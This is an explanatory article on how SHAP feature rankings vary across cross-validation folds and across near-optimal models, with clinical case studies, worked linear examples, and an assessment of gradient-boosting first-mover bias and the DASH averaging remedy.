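# Stability of SHAP feature rankings: variation across cross-validation folds and across near-optimal models

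## What are SHAP rankings, cross-validation folds and near-optimal models?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. It divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features, giving each feature a positive or negative share. A SHAP ranking orders the features by how much they move the output, measured as the average size of their shares over many predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer care, reports that SHAP is now by far the most popular technique of its kind in medical research. A SHAP ranking can change when researchers refit the same kind of model on different rows of data or replace the model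 with another that predicts equally well.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*. They tried to predict, from the records of 3,445 intensive-care patients with septic shock (a severe infection in which blood pressure collapses), which patients would stabilise within a day of starting drugs that raise the pressure. They had 27 features per patient, trained seven kinds of model on 70% of the patients and compared the models on the other 30%. They then ran SHAP on one of these models, a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The top five features in the SHAP ranking were mean arterial pressure over the first six hours, the lowest arterial pressure in those hours, age, platelet count, and the rate at which lactate cleared from the blood.

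Most readers would take away that list, but the model behind it scored barely higher than the others. Its AUC was 0.720, compared with 0.719 for plain logistic regression and 0.718 for three other models. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who stabilised above a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lu and colleagues say they chose the boosting machine as a representative nonlinear model, and they do not claim that it was better.

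### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for splitting a team's winnings among its players when the value of each player depends on who else is on the team. In SHAP the features are the players. Write F for the full set of d features, S for some subset of them, and v(S) for the model's expected output when it has only the features in S to go on. The Shapley value of feature j is then

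φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over all subsets S that leave out j.

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. The second is the change in the prediction when feature j joins the features in S. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes the same calculation more intuitively, as revealing the features to the model one at a time and averaging the change in the prediction when j is revealed over every possible order.

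Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature shares, only SHAP has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more.

The proof takes v as given, but someone has to choose it. Most trained models cannot run with missing inputs, so absent features need substitute values, which usually come from a set of real rows called the background data. To find v(S) for a patient, the software keeps the patient's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from a background row, and runs the model. It repeats this for every background row and averages the results. Lu and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen training patients. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note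 in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the official SHAP tutorials commonly use the same sample size. They also warn that the background is part of the definition of the SHAP value, so changing the background distribution changes the quantity being estimated, in addition to any sampling error.

Copying values this way ignores how features depend on each other. A patient whose lowest pressure was 75 may be given a mean pressure of 62 from a background row, which is impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious defect, since the model must then make predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data. The alternative is to average only over patients who match the known features, which statisticians call a conditional expectation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP that way and offered the copying method, which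 treats features as independent, as an approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the better definition. Their example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with two yes-or-no features that are always equal. The model ignores x₂, and the independent version gives it zero credit, but the conditional version gives it half because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, so the choice matters for nearly all real data. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lu and colleagues ran, uses the independent version.

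Calculating SHAP values exactly for a model with d features requires 2^(d − 1) subsets for each feature, or about 67 million when d is 27. Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of subsets, so two runs on the same model and the same patient can return different values. We call this variation explainer noise. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm that removes this noise.

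### From shares to a ranking

For a linear model the whole sum collapses. If absent features take their values independently from the background data, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives

φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ),

where wⱼ is the model's weight on feature j and the mean runs over the background rows. Take an invented model with two features, which scores a patient's outlook as 20 + 0.5 × pressure − 4 × lactate, and suppose that the background patients average 70 on pressure and 3 on lactate. Patient A has a pressure of 80 and a lactate of 4.

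With neither feature known, the expected score is 20 + 35 − 12 = 43. With pressure alone it is 48, with lactate alone 39, and with both it is 44. Pressure therefore adds 5 if it arrives first (48 − 43) and 5 if it arrives second (44 − 39). Its SHAP value is 5, which is also 0.5 × (80 − 70). Lactate gets −4 in either order. The shares sum to 1, the step from the average score of 43 to patient A's 44. (Lundberg and Lee's printed formula starts the sum from the intercept, here 20. That works only when the weighted feature means sum to zero; in general the starting point has to be the average prediction.)

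A ranking needs more than one patient. The rows whose predictions SHAP explains are the evaluation rows, and here there are four:

| Patient | Pressure | Lactate | SHAP value of pressure | SHAP value of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | +5 | −4 |
| B | 72 | 1 | +1 | +8 |
| C | 66 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 62 | 5 | −4 | −8 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 3 | 5 |

The standard way to rank features, also used in *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023), is to average the absolute SHAP values in each column. Lactate ranks first with 5 and pressure second with 3. If the signs were kept, pressure would score zero because its positive and negative values cancel.

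A small change in the patients explained or the background data can reverse this order. If we explain only patients A and C, pressure leads by 3.5 to 2. If we keep all four patients but draw the background from a sicker group with an average pressure of 58, pressure scores 6 and lactate scores 5. The model is the same in both cases. To tell whether a change of model has altered a ranking, we therefore need to keep the evaluation rows and background data fixed, or at least know how they changed. Lu and colleagues explained 300 patients from the held-out 30%.

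A feature can also rank near the bottom of a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values yet have a very large effect on the prediction for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues found such features when they applied SHAP to a model of death risk for 14,407 people in a US health survey. The people affected typically had a medical test result far out of range.

A SHAP ranking describes one model and does not show what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues do use causal language, but only about the program: its inputs cause its output, however the real features affect one another. Platelet count ranked fourth in the septic-shock model, but that alone is no reason to expect that raising a patient's platelets would steady the blood pressure. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, includes the same caution about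 embryo quality and the woman's age. Both can rank high in a model, but the ranking does not show what would happen if a doctor could change them.

### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation tests a modelling procedure on unseen data without permanently setting any data aside. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly splits the rows into k equal-sized groups, called folds. For each fold, the analyst trains a model on the other folds and measures its errors on that fold. This produces k fitted models, and each row is used for testing exactly once.

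Lu and colleagues split their training set of 2,413 patients into five folds, so each of the five models learned from about 1,930 patients and was tested on the remaining 480 or so. They compared AUCs to choose settings such as the number of trees.

Cross-validation was meant from the start to estimate predictive error, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, cite papers from 1974 to 1977 for that use. They prove that for ordinary linear regression, the estimate is closer to the average error of models trained on other samples of the same size from the same population than to the error of the model in hand, which is what one would like to know.

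Cross-validation already produces k fitted models, so computing a SHAP ranking for each and comparing them takes little extra computation. Researchers now do this to check the ranking itself. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, a study of diabetes prediction, compared the order of the top five features across five folds using Kendall's τ, a score that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The averages were 0.92 on one dataset and 0.88 on the other, and glucose and body mass index held the top two places in every fold. The paper concludes that this result supports the reliability of SHAP explanations for clinical use. The result supports only part of this conclusion, because the five models came from one modelling procedure and learned from heavily overlapping sets of patients. The scores measure how stable the ranking is when some of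 the training rows change, but they don't show which features a different, equally accurate kind of model would rank first.

Studies also differ in which patients' predictions they explain. *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* computed SHAP values in each fold for the patients that fold's model had not seen, then pooled the values. This keeps every explanation out of sample, but the evaluation rows change along with the model, and the four-patient example shows that changing the rows alone can reorder a ranking.

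### Near-optimal models

Five of the seven septic-shock models finished within 0.002 of one another. The formal name for a collection like this is a Rashomon set. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, a number that is lower when the model predicts better, and let f* be the best model in some class. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the analyst picks. Its members are the near-optimal models. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, brought it into statistics for the situation in which, as Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes it, many different models are equally good.

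Definitions of the set differ in the details. Poiret and colleagues describe L as the loss on the training data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as the expected loss over the whole population, and the benchmark can be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart for judging injuries in an emergency department, rather than the best model. The paper also interprets the set as the models that analysts might have ended up with had they cleaned the data differently or made other defensible choices.

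Membership in the set also depends on the loss function and the dataset, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes. In the septic-shock figures, when loss is 1 minus the AUC and ε is 0.002, the set contains the boosting machine, logistic regression, random forest, elastic net (a penalised form of regression) and XGBoost (another boosting method). When loss is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, a support vector machine replaces elastic net at the same ε, going by the printed figures. When loss is again based on the AUC but measured on the 453 patients from other hospitals whom Lu and colleagues used for outside validation, only the boosting machine and XGBoost remain.

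A tolerance of 0.002 is probably too strict. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC between the boosting machine and logistic regression ran from −0.015 to 0.016, so even a difference several times larger than the observed one could not have been detected with these data. At ε = 0.01, the support vector machine is near-optimal by AUC as well. The seventh model, k-nearest neighbours, trailed by 0.092 and is excluded at any reasonable tolerance.

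The seven models are a tiny sample of those that could have been fitted. For the boosting machine alone, Lu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings and kept the best, and some of the other 35 may well have been near-optimal too. Poiret and colleagues note that computing a full Rashomon set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, and that in practice researchers have to sample. Researchers can therefore examine only their candidate pool, the models they fitted and tested. Even if every near-optimal model in the pool ranks arterial pressure first, an equally accurate model outside it may rank a different feature first.

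## What changes and what stays fixed in each kind of variation?

A SHAP ranking comes out of two steps. Training produces a model f from the training data D, the modelling procedure A and a random seed s, which is the number that determines the software's random choices. Explaining then produces a ranking r from that model, the evaluation rows E, the background data B and the explainer M, such as Kernel SHAP with a certain number of sampled subsets:

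f = A(D, s)

r = R(f, E, B, M)

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) use a description of a training pipeline much like the first line to study why accuracy scores vary. For rankings, the second line also matters, because a change in any of the six inputs can reorder the features.

Internal variability is the change in r when D changes and the other five inputs stay the same. The analyst compares R(A(D₁, s), E, B, M) with R(A(D₂, s), E, B, M), where D₁ and D₂ are the training rows of two folds or two random resamples. Relative variability is the change in r when one near-optimal model replaces another and the data stay the same. The analyst compares R(f, E, B, M) with R(g, E, B, M), where f and g both belong to the Rashomon set for the same D. The names come from Poiret and colleagues, who define internal variability as "the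 variability caused by the cross-validation" and relative variability as "the variability caused by a switch of near-optimal models".

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) make a similar distinction for predictions in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on equally good models. They contrast the variance of a prediction f(x) over different datasets D with its variance over the models in the Rashomon set for a single D. If we replace f(x) with a feature's rank, these become measures of internal and relative variability. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) likewise lists two separate problems with measuring a feature's importance from one model: other good models may rely on other features, and the estimate can change when a single observation is swapped.

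Internal variability measures how much a ranking would change with other data from the same source, for instance if the hospital had happened to admit different patients. Relative variability measures how much it would change with another equally defensible model, for instance if a second team had received the same patient records and chosen logistic regression. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) explain in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that a slightly worse score on the training data does not make a model indefensible, because that model may perform better in use.

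Moving to another fold often changes B and E as well as D, because many analysts draw the background data from the training rows and explain the held-out rows. Poiret and colleagues kept E fixed by explaining the same separate test set throughout.

### Four combinations of low and high

Both kinds of variability are low when there are many patients, a few features with clearly different effects, and no other features that could stand in for them, because any accurate model then has to use the same features in roughly the same order. Both can also be low when the ranking is useless. For example, if the records include a treatment that doctors give only after the outcome is known, every model will probably rank it first on every fold.

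A feature ranking can have low internal variability but high relative variability when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose mean and lowest blood pressure are near-duplicates. One team's procedure always splits the credit between them, giving each a mean absolute SHAP value of 3, and age comes first with 4. Another team's procedure always uses mean pressure alone, which comes first with 6. Each team sees the same ranking on every fold, so neither can tell from its own folds that the other ranking exists. The fold-to-fold scores of around 0.9 in the diabetes study described earlier are compatible with this situation.

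The opposite combination, high internal and low relative variability, can arise when all the learners fit the same noise in a small sample. With 40 patients and 20 independent features unrelated to the outcome, the feature most strongly correlated with the outcome will typically have a correlation of about 0.34 by chance, ignoring the sign. Logistic regression, a random forest and a boosting machine all fit such associations, so all three will tend to rank that feature highly. In a new sample of 40 patients, there is a 95% chance that a different feature has the strongest correlation, and all three models will tend to rank that one highly instead.

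This case is hypothetical, and it could easily go undetected in cross-validation. With ten folds, any two training sets of 36 patients have 32 patients in common, so they also share most of the noise. Poiret and colleagues found high agreement between folds at some small sample sizes where the models predicted poorly, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Both kinds of variation are high when many different models fit almost equally well. Breiman gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them may fit within 1% of the best. A slight change in the data can then change which set fits best. He saw the same with decision trees. Removing a random 2–3% of the training rows could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

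A pair of trees like this can illustrate either internal or relative variability, because the definitions classify a change by how the analyst produced it. The analyst found the second tree by changing the data, so the difference is internal. But the second tree would probably also be near-optimal on the full data, and replacing the first tree with it would then be a case of relative variability.

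The Framingham heart data are a real dataset with high internal variability. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compares SHAP rankings on this dataset across the members of a bagging ensemble, in which each model learns from a different random resample. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two features in one member and near the bottom in some others. Resampling alone can't show whether the dataset's relative variability is also high.

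### A new random seed on the same data

Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. This is relative variability, because the data stayed fixed and the model changed. Ganesh and colleagues similarly treat the random seed as one of the developer's arbitrary choices, and Hwang and colleagues count changes of training seed as variation from the model.

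The new model must still be near-optimal, and some seeds produce models that are not. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on fixed data, varying one source of randomness at a time. On a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 points when only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) varied. Fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best one when the starting weights varied.

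Varying only the random seed also gives a narrow set of candidate models. A hundred networks with the same architecture may all produce a feature ranking that a random forest of equal accuracy would not reproduce.

Some studies vary seeds and data together. *RoSHAP* (2026) lists different train–test splits and different seeds as reasons why rankings change, and its method resamples the data and refits the model to capture the variation. This gives a fair estimate of the total variation but doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) varied only the seed, retraining the same kind of model on the same data, and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

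Using the same seed in every fold does not fully control training randomness. If the seed leads the software to sample rows 3, 17 and 40, those rows are different patients in each fold. Some of the apparent effect of the data may therefore be training randomness, and the analyst needs to run several seeds per fold to estimate how much.

### Settings retuned in every fold

Hyperparameters are settings the analyst chooses before training, such as the number and depth of trees. If the analyst tunes them again in every fold, fold 1 may get shallow trees and fold 2 deep ones, so both the data and the form of the model differ between the folds.

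Bouthillier and colleagues write the whole procedure as

P(D) = Opt(D, HOpt(D)),

where HOpt chooses the hyperparameters and Opt trains the model with them. In this notation tuning is part of the procedure. Retuning in every fold applies the same P to different data, so any change in the ranking is internal variability. An analyst who tunes once and then freezes the settings is studying a narrower procedure, Opt with fixed hyperparameters. Retuning tests whether the whole analysis would give the same ranking on other data, while freezing tests this for one configuration only.

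The choice matters most when several hyperparameter settings are nearly tied, because small differences between folds then decide which one is selected. Internal variability will include jumps between models that would have been near-optimal on either fold. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating the hyperparameter search with everything else fixed changed accuracy about as much, on average, as new starting weights did. They did not measure the effect on rankings.

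At its broadest, the procedure could be to train seven kinds of model and keep the best. In the septic-shock study, five models nearly tied, so the best model could easily differ from fold to fold. A switch from boosting to logistic regression would then count as internal variability. A figure for internal variability is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says what the procedure included. For example, Poiret and colleagues retuned "for each instance of a model", which could mean once per fold or once per sample size.

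Data cleaning raises the same issue. Ganesh and colleagues object that most formal work on Rashomon sets fixes a single cleaned dataset and so overlooks the choices made in cleaning it. In the notation used here, D is the raw records, and a rule for filling in missing blood tests is part of A. Two teams that apply different rules to the same patients' records therefore differ in procedure. If both teams' models are near-optimal, the difference between their rankings is relative variability.

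### A model that is near-optimal on only some folds

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, make the dataset an explicit part of the definition of a Rashomon set, because the same tolerance can admit different models on different data. The following invented losses show how, with ε = 0.010:

| Candidate | Loss on fold 1 | Loss on fold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.212 |
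| Random forest | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Boosting machine | 0.215 | 0.203 |

The limit is 0.210 on fold 1, which excludes the boosting machine, and 0.213 on fold 2, which includes all three models. If the boosting machine ranks the features differently from the other two models on both folds, relative variability will be higher on fold 2 simply because one more model qualified.

Real sets can vary far more than this. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples from a simulated dataset of 124 rows and computed the Rashomon set for each. The smallest set had ten models and the largest had over ten thousand. In one resample, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some good models did not rely on the feature at all. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it. An analyst would report high relative variability for this feature from the first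 resample and almost none from the second.

Donnelly and colleagues find the set of near-optimal models again for each resample and average the resulting distributions of importance. This compares only models that are good on the data at hand, but the set changes from one resample to the next. The alternative is to choose the models once, for example by their average loss over all folds. The set then stays constant, but some members may predict poorly on some folds. Poiret and colleagues chose three models per dataset at the start and refitted them on subsets as small as 16 rows, with no guarantee that all three were still near-optimal.

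### Other kinds of disagreement

Three other kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse with internal and relative variability. The table extends a comparison that Hwang and colleagues make:

| | What changes | What stays fixed | What is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | Training data | Procedure, evaluation rows, background, explainer | Rankings |
| Relative variability | Model, within the Rashomon set | Training data, evaluation rows, background, explainer | Rankings |
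| Explainer noise | Random draws during explanation | Fitted model, row explained | SHAP values |
| Disagreement between methods | Explanation method | Fitted model, row explained | Feature scores |
| Predictive multiplicity | Model, within the Rashomon set | Training data, row predicted | Predictions |

Hwang and colleagues illustrate explainer noise with a loan applicant whom a neural network rejects. One SHAP run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run on the same network ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. Because the network was not retrained, this difference is neither internal nor relative variability, but it can inflate both, since measuring either one requires running SHAP at least twice. Differences caused by randomly drawing new background rows from the same population also count as noise here, but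 those caused by deliberately switching to a sicker population do not, because the switch changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

Explanation methods can disagree even without noise. Hwang and colleagues credit Krishna and colleagues with naming this the disagreement problem. The independent and conditional versions of SHAP described earlier are a simple example. They measure different things about the same model, so refitting or replacing the model would not settle which version to use.

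Predictive multiplicity is the concept closest to relative variability, since both come from swapping one near-optimal model for another. Marx and colleagues define it as the existence of competing models that give conflicting predictions. In data on criminal reoffending, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. Conflicting predictions do not imply different feature rankings, or vice versa.

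An example from Marx and colleagues shows that predictions can change while the ranking stays the same. There are 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination of values. The outcome is positive when exactly one feature is "yes". No straight-line rule can get all four groups right, but four different rules each get three groups right, for an accuracy of 75%. Any two of these rules give different predictions for 50 of the 100 people. Yet if we code the predictions as 0 and 1 and use all 100 people as both evaluation rows and background, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for both features under every rule, so the features tie in all four rankings.

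SHAP rankings can also differ between models whose predictions are identical. If two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same prediction for every person in the data. The version of SHAP that treats features as independent gives all the credit to x₁ in f and to x₂ in g, so the rankings are opposite. Apicella and colleagues use the term decision-basis multiplicity for models that reach the same prediction from different features. Relative variability is broader because it covers any two near-optimal models, whether or not their predictions match.

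## Why can a ranking be stable across folds and still depend on the model?

Unlike x₁ and x₂ in the last example, real features are rarely identical. But when two features are strongly correlated, a model can shift weight from one to the other and lose very little accuracy, and collecting more data does not increase that loss. In a linear example with two features, we can calculate how each kind of variability depends on the size of the dataset.

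### Two features correlated at 0.99

Suppose that the outcome is

y = 1.2·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ + noise,

where the noise has variance 1, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Consider the linear models whose weights add up to 2, as the true weights do:

w₁ = 1 + t, w₂ = 1 − t.

The number t sets how a model divides the total between the features, and its best value is 0.2. Both features have the same average distance from the mean, so the SHAP ranking depends only on the weights, by the earlier formula for linear models. x₁ ranks first when t is positive, and x₂ ranks first when it is negative.

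Moving t away from 0.2 by an amount s changes each prediction by s(x₁ − x₂). The difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so the mean squared error rises by

2(1 − 0.99)s² = 0.02s².

Let ε be 0.005, which is half a percent of the best model's error. Then s can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the Rashomon set contains every t from −0.3 to 0.7.

| t | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Mean squared error | Ranked first |
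|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0050 | x₁ |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0000 | x₁ |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0008 | tie |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0050 | x₂ |

The model at t = −0.3 and the best model have opposite SHAP rankings, even though they explain nearly the same share of the variance in y (79.8% and 79.9%). Their predictions typically differ by 0.07, which is small compared with the predictions' standard deviation of about 2.

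Fitting the weights by least squares to n rows will not give t = 0.2 exactly. The variance of w₁ − w₂ over new samples is about 2/(n(1 − 0.99)), or 200/n. Since t is half of that difference, its standard deviation is √(50/n), which is 0.22 at 1,000 rows and 0.02 at 100,000. At 1,000 rows, x₂ would rank first in about 19% of new samples. At 100,000, it would rank first only if the estimate of t were too low by nine standard deviations.

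Ten-fold cross-validation shows only about a third of this spread, because the training sets overlap. At 1,000 rows the standard deviation of t across folds is about 0.08, so if the full sample gives t = 0.2, x₁ will usually rank first in all ten folds.

Caraker and colleagues give general versions of both calculations for noise variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of w₁ − w₂ is at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), and the width of the near-optimal range is proportional to √(ε/(1 − ρ)). Both grow without limit as the correlation approaches 1, but only the first contains n. More data therefore reduces internal variability but doesn't change the near-optimal range unless ε also changes.

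### Whether large datasets remove the Rashomon effect

Poiret and colleagues, citing Del Giudice (2022), report that the Rashomon effect tends to become less severe with larger datasets, and they hypothesise that explanations from near-optimal models converge as the sample grows. In the two-feature example, whether they converge depends on how the analyst sets ε. The table compares a fixed ε of 0.005 with two that start at that value and shrink in proportion to 1/√n and 1/n.

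| Rows | Standard deviation of t, new samples | Same, ten folds | Near-optimal t, ε fixed | Near-optimal t, ε ∝ 1/√n | Near-optimal t, ε ∝ 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.3 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.3 to 0.7 | −0.08 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.008 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The reversed ranking drops out of the Rashomon set once ε falls below 0.0008, the increase in loss from moving t from 0.2 to 0. ε reaches that threshold at 6,250 rows if it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and at about 39,000 rows if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If ε is fixed at 0.005, the reversed ranking stays in the set regardless of the number of rows.

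If ε = c/n, the near-optimal range extends √c standard deviations either side of the fitted t at every sample size, and c = 3.84 gives the usual 95% confidence interval. This choice admits only models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one, so the range shrinks as fast as the sampling error. A fixed ε instead reflects a judgement about which differences in accuracy matter in use. For example, a hospital that would accept an AUC of 0.719 instead of 0.720 has no reason to reject it when it has a hundred times as many patients.

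If the true weights were equal, even a shrinking ε would not settle the order. The best t would be 0, so any ε above zero would admit both orders, and each feature would rank first in half of all new samples, however large the samples were.

According to a theorem in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), recovering the whole population's Rashomon set from n rows requires raising the loss threshold by a margin that allows for sampling error. A larger sample permits a smaller margin, so the estimated set gets closer to the population's set, but the population's set can still contain many models.

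*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) concludes that, for a fixed ε above zero, the number of models in the Rashomon set grows exponentially with the number of records. This count distinguishes models by which records' predictions they flip, so more records allow more combinations. A larger count does not imply that feature importance varies more. In the two-feature example, the range of t is the same at every n.

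Agreement can also rise with sample size because the fitted models all approach the best one. Two procedures that both converge to t = 0.2 will agree on a large dataset, even though the fixed range still contains reversed models that neither procedure produces. Other procedures include choices that more data does not change. Suppose one team drops x₁ because it nearly duplicates x₂ and costs more to measure. The team's model explains 79.3% of the variance, and its error of 1.029 makes it near-optimal at ε = 0.03. It ranks x₂ first on every fold at every sample size, while a least-squares model fitted by another team with both features and 100,000 rows ranks x₁ first on every fold.

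### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

In that example a person chose between the correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that gradient boosting makes such choices arbitrarily and then reinforces them. Boosting trains its trees in sequence, and each tree fits the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it. They describe the process as follows:

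1. Two correlated features offer nearly the same improvement at the first split. A tiny numerical difference, or the random sample of rows and columns, decides which one the tree uses.
2. The tree removes part of that feature's signal from the residuals. Because of the correlation, it removes part of the other feature's signal too.
3. The remaining residuals slightly favour the feature already in use, so later trees tend to choose it again.
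4. Over hundreds of trees the advantage accumulates, and SHAP correctly reports that the model relies mostly on that feature.

The third step is the hardest to justify. Caraker and colleagues support it with a small calculation in which y equals feature A plus noise, and feature B has correlation ρ with A. After one boosting step on A, the gain from using A again is 1/ρ² times the gain from using B, or 1.23 times at ρ = 0.9. But the ratio was already 1/ρ² before the first step, because y depends on A and not on B, so the calculation does not show that being chosen first gives a feature an advantage.

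When A and B contribute equally, simple linear boosting favours the feature it did not just choose. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model keeps a tenth of each fitted step. A step on A then leaves 90% of A's covariance with the target but 91% of B's, so the next step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation in linear boosting. They attribute the concentration in real models to three properties of trees: threshold splits, nested splits, and the random subset of columns that each tree may use. The evidence for first-mover bias is therefore experimental.

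In the most direct experiment, Caraker and colleagues took a group of five equally important features correlated at 0.9 and measured the top feature's share of the group's importance. The share grew steadily as they added trees to a single model, but it stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results.

### Averaging SHAP over independently trained models

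Their proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), is a procedure for that averaging. The analyst trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, allowing each tree to use only 10% to 50% of the features. The analyst then keeps the models whose validation scores are close to the best and, from these, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use. The analyst computes SHAP values for each selected model on the same held-out rows and averages them. In a simpler version, seed averaging, the analyst trains 30 models with identical settings but different seeds.

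Caraker and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. They repeated each test 50 times with new data and averaged the Spearman correlations between the resulting importance scores. The average is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 tuned models | One model with about 15,000 trees | Seed averaging | DASH |
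|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The very large model was the least stable at every level, which Caraker and colleagues take as strong evidence that sequential training causes the instability. But that model also predicted poorly. At a correlation of 0.9, its typical prediction error was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the tuned model, a gap wider than the 0.08 tolerance they used to filter models for DASH. Its error was higher than the tuned model's even at zero correlation, where no feature can stand in for another. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of sequential training with the effect of a poor fit.

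The averaging results are more convincing evidence that averaging helps than of why it helps, since averaging reduces independent noise from any source. They do suggest that correlated features are the main source here, because seed averaging gained only 0.003 over the tuned model when the features were uncorrelated, but 0.028 when the correlation was 0.95.

On real datasets, Caraker and colleagues kept the data split fixed and changed only the seeds, so any change in the ranking came from the model. The Wisconsin breast cancer data have 30 features, with 21 pairs whose absolute correlation is above 0.9. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.376 for the tuned model, compared with 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.925 for DASH. On a dataset of superconducting materials, DASH raised the rank correlation from 0.840 to 0.964, although averaging the best-scoring models without selecting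 for diversity reached 0.976. On California house prices, with eight features and milder correlations, the rise from 0.969 to 0.978 was not statistically significant.

In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9 to separate the variation in importance due to the data from that due to the model. For the tuned model, the seed accounted for 40.6% of the variation and the data for 37.6%. DASH, which averages over models, reduced the seed's contribution by 86% and the data's by 31%. Averaging therefore mainly reduced the variation due to the seed, and most of the remaining variation came from the data.

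How well DASH performs depends on the form of the relationship being modelled. With a nonlinear outcome and a correlation of 0.9, it scored 0.887, compared with 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.811 for the tuned model. At a correlation of 0.5, all three scored between 0.850 and 0.860. Caraker and colleagues suggest that models of nonlinear data may learn different interactions between features, and that averaging does not resolve this disagreement.

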